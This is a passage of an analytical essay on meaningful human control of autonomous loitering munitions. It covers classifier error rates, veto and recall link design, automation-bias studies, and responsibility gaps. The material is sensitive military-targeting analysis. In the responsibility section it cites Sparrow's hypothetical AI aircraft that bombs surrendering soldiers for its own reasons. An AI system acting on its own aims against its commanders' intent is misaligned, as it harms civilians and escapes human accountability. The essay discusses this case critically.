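The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. A battery near Karbala mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to Central Command's findings in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that one of the two aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what caused such incidents.

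The Board's report also provides a real case of the arithmetic in the valley. During 30 days of war, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the eleven targets in these figures (nine missiles and two aircraft). The classifier's own error rate may have been higher than one in 20,000, because crews could have held fire after other false classifications.

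The Patriots probably intercepted all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. Tighter criteria that fitted only the weapons Iraq was known to have could have missed a missile it had bought in secret. The Board thought the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

Testing had already exposed part of the problem. The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

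### Results from the front line

Newer reports from the war in Ukraine on the Russian V2U drone do not establish how often it attacks the wrong thing. To measure that, a tester would need to know how many vehicles the drone examined, what each one was, and which ones it matched to a target.

A hit rate does not capture most of this. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and confirms that 70 destroyed military vehicles. The other 30 may have run out of power, lost their way, crashed into a decoy or hit a family car. In Lebanon, the clearance teams could at least count shell parts on the ground, but a loitering munition destroys its own record when it explodes, and jamming may have stopped it from sending pictures back.

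Even a complete record from one place might not apply elsewhere. A classifier might recognise 95% of military vehicles but also mistake 20% of civilian ones for military. About 98% of its matches would be right on a stretch of front that most civilians have left, where there are ten military vehicles for every civilian one. An army could truthfully report that the weapon almost never picks the wrong vehicle. In the valley with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 others, the same classifier would make about 200 false matches, and fewer than 5% of its matches would be right.

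## Keeping a human decision open after launch

The staff's knowledge of the valley starts to go out of date as soon as the munition takes off. Whether anyone can act on newer information depends on how the designers connect the operator to the weapon. They have four main options:

- *Approval of each target.* The munition finds a vehicle, sends a picture and keeps circling. It strikes only if the operator says yes.
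- *Veto.* The munition sends a picture of its target and strikes after, say, 20 seconds unless the operator says no.
- *Recall.* The operator can cancel the whole mission but does not judge individual targets.
- *No contact.* After launch, only the fixed rule limits what the munition does.

| Arrangement | Information the operator needs | Time available | Communications | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
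| Approval | What the target is and who is near it now | As long as the munition can circle | Picture down, short answer up | No strike |
| Veto | The same | The length of the window | The same, without a break during the window | The strike goes ahead, unless silence counts as a no |
| Recall | Any news that changes the mission, from any source | Until the warhead can no longer turn away | Short order up | The mission continues, unless permission has to be renewed |
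| No contact | None after launch | None | None | Nothing changes |

Over a slow link of 100 kilobits per second, a 200-kilobyte picture takes 16 seconds to arrive, while a 100-byte recall order takes less than a hundredth of a second. If the munition starts a 20-second veto countdown when it begins sending the picture, the operator has only four seconds to look at it. The countdown should start only when the operator's console confirms that the picture has arrived.

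The link also has to reach the weapon. Some missiles let a person intervene during flight, but this usually requires an aircraft with a datalink and a line of sight to the missile, according to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can send imagery back by satellite instead.

Makers of loitering munitions generally advertise that an operator must approve a strike, and often that the operator can also call it off. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), operators have to check a target visually before authorising a strike, and on many models they can "wave off" the attack if civilians enter the area. But some models also appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without an operator. On those models, the requirement for human approval may be only a software setting,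 so a buyer should find out who can change it.

### An approval that goes out of date

Suppose an operator studies a fresh picture of one type A vehicle beside an orchard, approves an attack on it and launches the munition at minute 0. At minute 25, a tractor pulling a trailer full of fruit pickers stops next to the vehicle. The warhead is due to land at minute 30. It takes 20 seconds to fall and can steer away until 8 seconds before impact, so the last chance to steer it away from the pickers comes at 29 minutes 52 seconds.

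The approval at minute 0 does not protect the pickers, even though a person looked carefully at that vehicle. A second approval just before release would protect them if they are in the image and the operator notices them. A veto window at minute 29 would also do so, but the operator would have less time to notice them.

Recall works only if somebody else sees the tractor. A scout might report it at minute 26, and headquarters might send the order at minute 28. But recall cancels the whole mission, including a strike on another vehicle in an empty field, so an officer might hesitate too long to protect the pickers.

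With no contact, the strike goes ahead unless a fixed limit stops it. A 20-minute limit would prevent this strike, and more generally it caps how old the staff's information can get. If civilians arrive near the vehicle at random, on average once every 100 minutes, and then stay, the chance that some have arrived within *t* minutes of the last look is

$$1 - e^{-t/100}$$

This is 26% after 30 minutes, 10% after 10 minutes and 0.3% after 20 seconds. Shortening the mission therefore helps a lot, but looking again just before the strike helps more.

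A smaller area helps if the staff can keep people out of it. If scouts can close the only track into the orchard, and civilians then arrive once every 1,000 minutes on average, the risk of one arriving within 30 minutes falls from 26% to 3%. Shrinking the area around a busy crossroads would do little to protect people at the crossroads.

Suppose that instead of pickers arriving, the crew abandon the vehicle at minute 25. It still matches the target profile, and it may still be a lawful target because the enemy could recover it. But the crew may be surrendering a few metres away, or the vehicle may no longer be worth a warhead. An operator with up-to-date information can consider both possibilities. A timer can prevent the strike, but it would also prevent one on a vehicle about to fire.

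### When the link fails

A weapon that needs human approval to attack does not attack if it receives no signal. Under an ordinary veto or recall arrangement, the weapon attacks unless a human stops it, so an enemy who jams the link removes the human decision but leaves the weapon armed.

A designer can reverse this by making permission expire, as with the renewal codes for tanks, but much sooner. Headquarters might send a signed "continue" message every 20 seconds, and the munition would stop attacking after a minute without one. If jamming began at minute 24, permission would expire at about minute 25 and the pickers would be safe.

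One objection is that an enemy could then protect every vehicle with a jammer. In response, an article by independent researcher Burak Oktenli for the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes that designers decide in advance what a weapon may still do in poor conditions. For example, it might lose permission to strike but continue to navigate, follow a vehicle or fly to a designated area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree. This reduces the benefit of jamming but does not remove it, because a munition that only watches an air-defence vehicle doesn't open the valley to helicopters.

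Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens when the link or the sensors recover. If one good position reading or a second of contact restores full permission, an enemy can switch a jammer on and off to influence when the weapon may fire. Oktenli therefore wants the system to cut permissions immediately but restore them slowly. To regain them, the munition might need 20 seconds of unbroken contact, a position reading that agrees with its inertial sensor, and a new answer from the operator. A ship's defences under heavy attack would need to recover faster.

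The article also proposes tying each authorisation to the evidence behind it. If the munition loses sight of the approved vehicle at minute 12 and finds a similar one at minute 14, the approval should lapse. These ideas still need trials, but testers can check them fairly easily by jamming the weapon while recording, second by second, what it is permitted to do.

### Whether people judge what they approve

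An operator who approves every proposal adds little except delay. Two earlier experiments gave reason to worry about automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 19% for people least familiar with AI, rose to 29% as familiarity increased, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. A little familiarity may make people more willing to follow a machine. But the advice was sometimes right, so many of these changes were improvements.

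*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger effect. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 participants in the second experiment did so in 67.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

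These participants could not look at the symbol again, so if they doubted their memory, the only other information they had was a second opinion. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they cannot check. An operator with a clear picture of the vehicle is in a better position, but one with a blurred picture and the label "type A" may not be.

More recent studies with military participants found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the aircraft task in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to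 the study's statistical model.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of those rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably include rounds in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so they may overstate distrust of AI. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

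*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting work. Its researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if they expected high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

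This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice, but their willingness to approve does not show whether they can catch mistakes. A person who distrusts AI could still approve the wrong building or reject the right one.

AI labels had no significant effect on whether trainee officers in Australia chose to shoot in an experiment. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked trainees to play gunners deciding whether to shoot a person who might be armed. They showed video clips to 54 trainees and blurred versions to another 27. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. With samples this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

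The trainees often misjudged what they saw. In one series, the person held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. In the clear clips with military clothing and wrong labels, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly when the person held the rifle and 32% when the person held the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve the decisions, and most trainees remained confident when they were wrong. An operator can therefore make a real judgement and resist automation bias, but still shoot someone holding a camera.

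### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments with volunteers can show that a particular display or time limit changes decisions, but not how often a trained crew will make the same mistake. Crews differ from volunteers in some ways that raise the error rate and in others that lower it.

Experience seems to reduce automation bias, though the best figures come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When those ratings were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that automation bias disappeared only among doctors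 with at least 11 years of experience. Experienced officers might therefore do better than the West Point cadets did, since most cadets are in their early twenties, but these results give no reason to expect officers to be immune.

Reliable equipment may make crews less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. An operator whose munition has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to look closely at the next picture.

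Crews also get tired and frightened. Bode and Watts note that soldiers who carry small loitering munitions in backpacks will use them close to the fighting, rather than in the control rooms shown in advertisements. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an undersea threat-detection experiment in which fatigue did not reduce detection when people had automatic cues, but made them more confident in their false alarms. An operator's confidence late in a shift is therefore poor evidence that a target is real.

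For the same reason, reports that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target from the Lavender system do not settle the matter. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the more important choice was the level of confidence commanders accepted. If so, that choice may have shaped the strikes more than any operator's approval did.

### A calm rule or a rushed approval

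Supporters of fixed rules can argue that people decide better in an office, with maps, lawyers and rest, than in a few seconds under attack. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that blocked attacks on anything the system classed as civilian might have saved the people on the airliner.

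The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 relied on a wrong classification, based on criteria that people had written in advance. A fixed rule misses whatever its writers did not foresee, such as the fruit pickers. Operators tend to fail because they are rushed, tired or too trusting, or because they misread a picture. Because rules and operators fail for largely different reasons, a designer can require both to approve a target. The lock stops the operator from approving a target outside the box, and the operator can still reject one that the lock would permit.

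In the busy valley from the earlier example, the classifier passed 9.5 correct matches and 10 false ones on average. If an operator rejects 80% of the false matches and 10% of the correct ones, 8.55 correct and 2 false matches remain, so the correct share rises from 49% to 81%. If the operator rejects only 20% of the false matches and still rejects 10% of the correct ones, the correct share rises only to 52%. The lock and the approval step are the same in both cases, so a buyer needs to know how well the operators reject false matches.

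Workload can easily cause that drop. If one munition sends 19 or 20 matches in 40 minutes, the operator has about two minutes for each. With four munitions, the average falls to about 30 seconds, and several matches may arrive at once. A fixed limit on how many munitions one person supervises would protect the quality of the approvals, and software can enforce the limit because doing so only requires counting.

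Fixed limits can also restrain operators who make no mistakes. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find and attack them all. In their example, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. Careful operators could approve each strike lawfully and still cause far more destruction in total. One of their proposals is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

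When there is no time or no link to consult the operator, the designer has to choose whether the weapon follows its rule or waits. Following the rule is probably better for a ship under missile attack on the open sea. But if a munition circling over farms gets no answer, it should normally not strike, because its targets, air-defence vehicles, seldom have to be destroyed within seconds.

### What the interface can do

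The operator can judge only what appears on the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft run low on fuel. The software has removed the alternatives before the commander starts to compare them. If the valley munition finds three type A vehicles, its operator should see all three, including the one in an empty field, and the ground around each.

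The display should also show how uncertain a match is. A statement such as "About half the matches in this area are wrong" may be more useful than a classifier score. An operator who sees "0.93" may read it as a 93% chance that the target is real, even in the busy valley, where only about half of the matches are. A general warning is probably too weak, since most people deferred to Holbrook and colleagues' robot even though it described itself as fallible.

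The evidence that people use information about reliability is encouraging but incomplete. Cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, but they varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. Relying on such a description is good only if it is true.

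Explanations carry a similar risk. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detail made people as willing to approve AI-supported strikes as those supported by human analysts. The abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation, but a persuasive explanation could still lead someone to approve a strike on a wrong match. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs work best when they prompt people to check the machine's output independently. For the munition, that means showing the raw picture and the reconnaissance photograph beside the label.

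Designers could hide the label until the operator has recorded a first judgement. This is sensible but not sufficient, because participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments answered first and many still changed their minds. The picture should stay on the screen so that the operator can look again if the label differs from that judgement.

No experiment here directly tests whether requiring a stated reason improves decisions to strike. The nearest evidence is a study of healthy meal planning by Buçinca and colleagues, which Holbrook and colleagues cite. It found that measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. Operators asked to write a reason could soon be entering "valid military target" routinely. A better form would ask for something the operator has to look for, such as how many people are within 100 metres of the vehicle and when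 the picture was taken.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. Such a law could set a minimum decision time. That would make reflexive approval harder, but extra time helps only if the operator has something to examine. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked over their first judgement and still often reversed it.

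A buyer can test all these measures by inserting known wrong targets into exercises. If the crew sees 20 pictures of buses labelled "type A" among several hundred correct matches and approves 16 of the buses, it has rejected only 20% of the false matches, even if it filled in the form carefully.

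## Tracing who made the decision

People approved the rule and the area before the munition dived on the radar beside the farmhouse, but nobody considered that particular radar. Whether approving the rule and the area counts as human judgement affects whose work an investigator should examine after a bad strike and whose work a buyer should examine beforehand.

### The case for a written rule

Societies govern mostly by general rules. Legislators set a speed limit without knowing who will break it, and the limit is still their decision when a camera enforces it. Similarly, officers who write rules of engagement for a checkpoint decide weeks ahead when soldiers may shoot at an approaching car. If that counts as human judgement, the rule for the valley seems to count too. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) takes roughly this view and holds that a chain of responsibility "is always present" behind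 an autonomous weapon.

The comparison leaves out the soldier at the checkpoint, who can see that a driver who ignored the warning is elderly and fumbling for the brake. People who write orders rely on soldiers to notice such things, so they can leave much unsaid. The munition applies only its five conditions, so the staff who write them have to anticipate everything a soldier would have noticed.

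But soldiers also use their discretion badly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) opposes these weapons but lists fear, prejudice and sadism among the human failings that their supporters hope to avoid. A fixed rule will still block a strike outside the permitted area even if the crew has just lost two friends.

People can also inspect a written rule. A lawyer who reads the conditions for the valley can object before anyone dies that they omit the villages, whereas nobody can read a gunner's intentions. This is a strong argument for the four measured conditions but a much weaker one for "*x* is type A", which depends on a classifier that nobody can read line by line and a threshold that somebody chose. A committee could therefore debate the written rule thoroughly and still not know what the weapon will attack.

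Binding people in advance can also prevent mercy. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, so a pilot who may lawfully bomb a retreating lorry can let it go. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) therefore argues that the human capacity to go beyond the letter of the law matters even if a machine would follow the law better. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI similarly argues that programming a weapon to attack every lawful target it finds turns a permission into a "non-discretionary directive". Arkin's governor has this problem because it allows an attack only if some rule requires one, which leaves no targets that the drone may either attack or spare.

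Designers can write some restraint into the rule, such as the limit of two strikes, but not mercy for a case they did not foresee, such as a crew carrying a wounded comrade away from their vehicle.

This loss of mercy comes from the instruction to attack whatever the interlock permits, not from the interlock itself. The interlock can only block attacks, so an operator who approves each strike is still just as free to spare a target. The same five conditions can therefore limit a person's judgement in one weapon and replace it in another, and a specification should state which is intended.

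### A duty to consider each case

Lieblich's objection comes from administrative law, the law on how public authorities use their powers. In many modern conflicts, an advanced military fights an armed group in a territory whose government can't protect the people there. Lieblich argues that the attacker then holds power over individual civilians much as a public authority does, and should follow similar principles. One is that officials with discretion must not "fetter" it by deciding every case in advance. This respects the individual and leads to better decisions in the long run, since nobody can foresee every complicated situation. Lieblich interprets the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in line with this principle, and concludes that a weapon that cannot exercise discretion must not make the final decision to attack. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich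 and Benvenisti, 2016) develops the argument at length.

Lieblich argues that people exercise discretion too early, when they program or launch the weapon, so nobody exercises it when it is needed. Lieblich also argues that a commander probably can't predict how such a weapon will behave, and that a weapon the commander can predict exactly is too simple to satisfy the law.

The claim that a predictable weapon is too simple to comply with the law is the weaker part of the argument, since a simple weapon can comply where it has little to tell apart. Phalanx, for example, doesn't need to recognise civilian vehicles on the open sea. Lieblich replies that even where there are no civilians, enemy soldiers may be wounded or surrendering, so somebody still has to check. That is persuasive for a weapon that targets people but hardly applies to one that targets incoming missiles.

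Supporters of fixed rules can also point to weapons that armed forces have used for decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that anti-radiation missiles and certain anti-armour weapons already count as autonomous under a broad definition. An artillery crew can't reconsider after firing a shell, so anyone who accepts artillery but rejects autonomous munitions has to explain how much time between the human decision and the strike is too much. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues for "a lower threshold of human agency" in the steps that lead to an attack, which would allow some but not all delegation.

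One of the cases Lieblich cites, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, suggests when an authority may decide by a fixed rule. The company wanted investment grants for thousands of gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but the ministry had a rule against grants for items under £25. Britain's highest court allowed the rule. It held that an authority may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

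For a weapon, that would mean a fixed rule plus a way to raise an exception. If a scout who sees fruit pickers beside the vehicle can reach someone with the power to stop the strike, the staff have followed a policy while staying open to exceptions. If nobody can contact the munition, nobody can act on what the scout has seen. The comparison is imperfect because the fruit pickers can't argue their own case, as the company could, but it gives a designer something definite to build.

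Another reply is that the munition could hold fire whenever a situation is complicated. Lieblich points out that recognising a complicated situation itself takes discretion. Designers would have to use a cruder trigger instead, such as the earlier check for people within 100 metres.

### Who defines an "air-defence vehicle"

The commander wanted to destroy "air defences", meaning whatever could shoot at the helicopters. The targeting board reduced this to "type A". Someone then had to mark which of thousands of pictures showed a type A vehicle.

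Some of those pictures are hard to label. A burnt-out type A vehicle is still a type A vehicle, but it threatens nobody. If labellers are told to go by vehicle model, the classifier will learn to identify wrecks as type A, and the munition may dive on one while villagers are stripping it for scrap. The person who labels the wreck decides what the munition will attack, and may not know what the pictures are for.

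A classifier can also learn a distinction that nobody chose. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. If most pictures of type A vehicles came from dirt tracks, the munition might treat a dirt track as evidence of a target, and an investigator would find nobody who had decided that it should.

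The threshold is a more deliberate choice. Suppose testers measured the classifier at three settings, and the box again contains 10 type A vehicles and 1,000 others:

| Threshold | Type A vehicles matched | Type A vehicles missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the army sent enough munitions to strike every match, choosing 0.90 over 0.97 would destroy 1.5 more air-defence vehicles and cause eight more wrongful strikes, or about five for each extra vehicle. Choosing 0.80 would destroy another 0.4 vehicles and cause 20 more wrongful strikes, or 50 for each extra vehicle. Someone who settles on 0.90 has in effect decided that destroying one more air-defence vehicle is worth about five wrongful strikes but not 50, a judgement few officers would sign if it were written out that way.

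The trade-off also depends on the place. With only 50 other vehicles in the box, choosing 0.90 over 0.97 adds about one wrongful strike for every four extra targets. An engineer who picks 0.90 at a test range can't know what trade-off it will produce, because an officer draws the box later. The engineer should therefore publish the error rates at several settings, and an officer who knows the traffic should choose among them and sign for the choice. To prevent an officer from loosening the rule in a hurry, the software could allow only settings at or above an approved minimum.

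### Whether anyone is responsible

In a 2007 paper that shares its title with Article 36's, Sparrow, in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the blame:

- The programmers can't control or predict a system that learns, and if they disclosed its limits, responsibility passes to the people who use it.
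- The commander did not control a choice that the machine made for itself.
- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that someone must be answerable for every death in war. He argues that no one would be answerable for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, so using one would be unethical. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap.

The valley munition is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft because it has no aims of its own and can't revise its rule. Sparrow grants that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose commander accepts that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for them. By that standard, a fixed rule and a frozen classifier help avoid a gap in responsibility because they keep the weapon closer to artillery.

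Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap even for Sparrow's aircraft. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to credit a weapon with genuine decisions but not with responsibility for them. Sparrow had compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) use the same comparison against him. They argue that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is plainly responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed, because people who entrust a dangerous task to someone incompetent are responsible for the results. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law also has doctrines for people who direct the acts of others.

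Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Victims' families would then know who is responsible, and the person who signs might be more careful. But as with Arkin's responsibility advisor, the signature isn't evidence that anyone exercised judgment.

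Oimann (2022), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, found that scholars disagree about whether a responsibility gap exists, whether it is new and whether anyone can close it.

Simpson and Müller also describe a smaller gap in responsibility that matters more for interlocks. Suppose engineers design a bridge for vehicles of up to 5 tons. The driver is responsible if a 7-ton lorry brings it down, and the builders are responsible if it falls because they put too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For autonomous weapons, public authorities would regulate it, engineers would build to it and commanders would stay within the stated conditions of use. A permissible weapon might then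 attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

They require that the weapon put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Both conditions are hard to check because little reliable data comes back from the front line.

The valley munition would come close to one false match per 100 correct ones only if there were little other traffic and the threshold were high. A tolerance level therefore has to specify the surroundings as well as the weapon, just as the bridge's limit specifies the load. An investigator should be able to find out who decided how many deaths to tolerate, even if nobody is to blame for a death within the tolerance.

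### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the system should detect any children at the target, without reporting children who are not there. If people's reasons for the attack change, its behaviour should change too.

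*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

The system can respond to the reasons of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator's, so a fixed rule can meet both conditions. On this view, a person does not have to decide shortly before each attack, although some critics of autonomous weapons demand this. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following NATO's targeting procedure is enough, because commanders may not understand the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before a launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether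 the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained.

Phalanx tracks its crew's reasons fairly well. The crew wants to stop whatever is about to hit the ship, and an object that turns away no longer meets the conditions for firing. The valley munition does worse because it continues even if the helicopters' flight is cancelled, unless somebody recalls it. Adding a recall link therefore improves tracking even if the classifier stays the same. Changing the surroundings also improves tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists, and the equivalent here is to close the valley road.

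A team can estimate how well a rule tracks the reasons of the officers who wrote it. It could simulate 100 strikes that the rule permits, including strikes on a radar beside a farmhouse and a vehicle whose crew has fled, and ask those officers which ones they would have refused. If they refuse 12, they would probably refuse between 6% and 20% of all the strikes the rule permits, provided that the simulations resemble the valley. Each refusal also points to a condition missing from the rule.

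Meeting both conditions does not make an attack right. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians and still uses it for an unlawful attack, the commander is culpable because they have control over the weapon.

A weapon can fail the tracing condition even if everyone means well. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, the programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the system. Nobody both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it, so there is a responsibility gap even without sophisticated AI. An interlock can make this gap more likely, because the engineer may trust the area limit to keep the classifier out of situations it can't handle, while the commander trusts the certified lock to stop the classifier's mistakes.

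### The nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can end up protecting the technology's reputation instead, by absorbing the blame for a failure they only partly controlled.

Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Headlines blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water had drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off pumps they needed. Two days earlier, a worker had left other valves closed after a test. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor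 despite weeks of trouble with a pipe.

On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This one had done that, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

A certified interlock could put an operator in the same position. Suppose the valley munition detects a crane lorry inside the box, sends a picture and allows 20 seconds for a veto. The operator misses the mistake and the munition strikes. Investigators test the lock and find that all five conditions were true, at least as the munition measured them, so they turn to the operator. Adding a veto may therefore do more to protect the manufacturer than the lorry driver.

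Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to detect the fault, and that months of inquiry came before the publicity. But Elish does not treat operators as blameless, since the crews in both main cases made serious mistakes. An investigator can judge an operator fairly only after establishing what the operator could see, how long they had and what they had the power to do.

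A recent strike shows that saying a human made the decision can settle little. On 28 February 2026, an American airstrike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

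No autonomous weapon was involved, and Petraeus may well be right. But according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the basic problem was that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record. If so, the person who gave final approval may have relied on someone else's old judgement. To assign responsibility, investigators would need to know who listed the site, when, and whose job it was to recheck it.

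### A delegation record

A delegation record, completed before a strike, lists each choice behind the engagement, who made it, when, with what information, and who could have changed it. The Geneva group's final report no longer mentions traceability, so a buyer who wants such a record has to require it in the contract.

Suppose the valley munition destroys a crane lorry from the quarry 31 minutes after launch. Its record might look like this:

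| Choice | Who decided | When | Knowing what | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile: type A vehicles | A targeting board, with legal advice | 14 months before | Only the enemy used type A | The board |
| Training labels | A contractor's labelling team | 12 months before | Pictures without places or dates; a guide that did not mention crane lorries | The contractor, or the programme office on request |
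| Threshold: 0.90 | No name recorded; it was the software's default setting | 10 months before | Unknown; a test report from that month showed that the classifier confused crane lorries with type A | The programme office, which had not read the report |
| Area: 20 km by 10 km | The planning officer | The evening before | A map that showed the quarry, but not the test report | The planning officer, until launch |
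| Duration: 40 minutes | The planning officer | The evening before | The helicopters' timetable | The planning officer, until launch |
| Activation | The commander | 05:10 | A scouts' report of ten air-defence vehicles, but not the quarry's working hours | The commander, by not launching or by recall |
| Engagement: this crane lorry | Nobody; the munition matched it with a score of 0.93 | 05:41 | One camera image | The watch officer, by recall, but without seeing the image |

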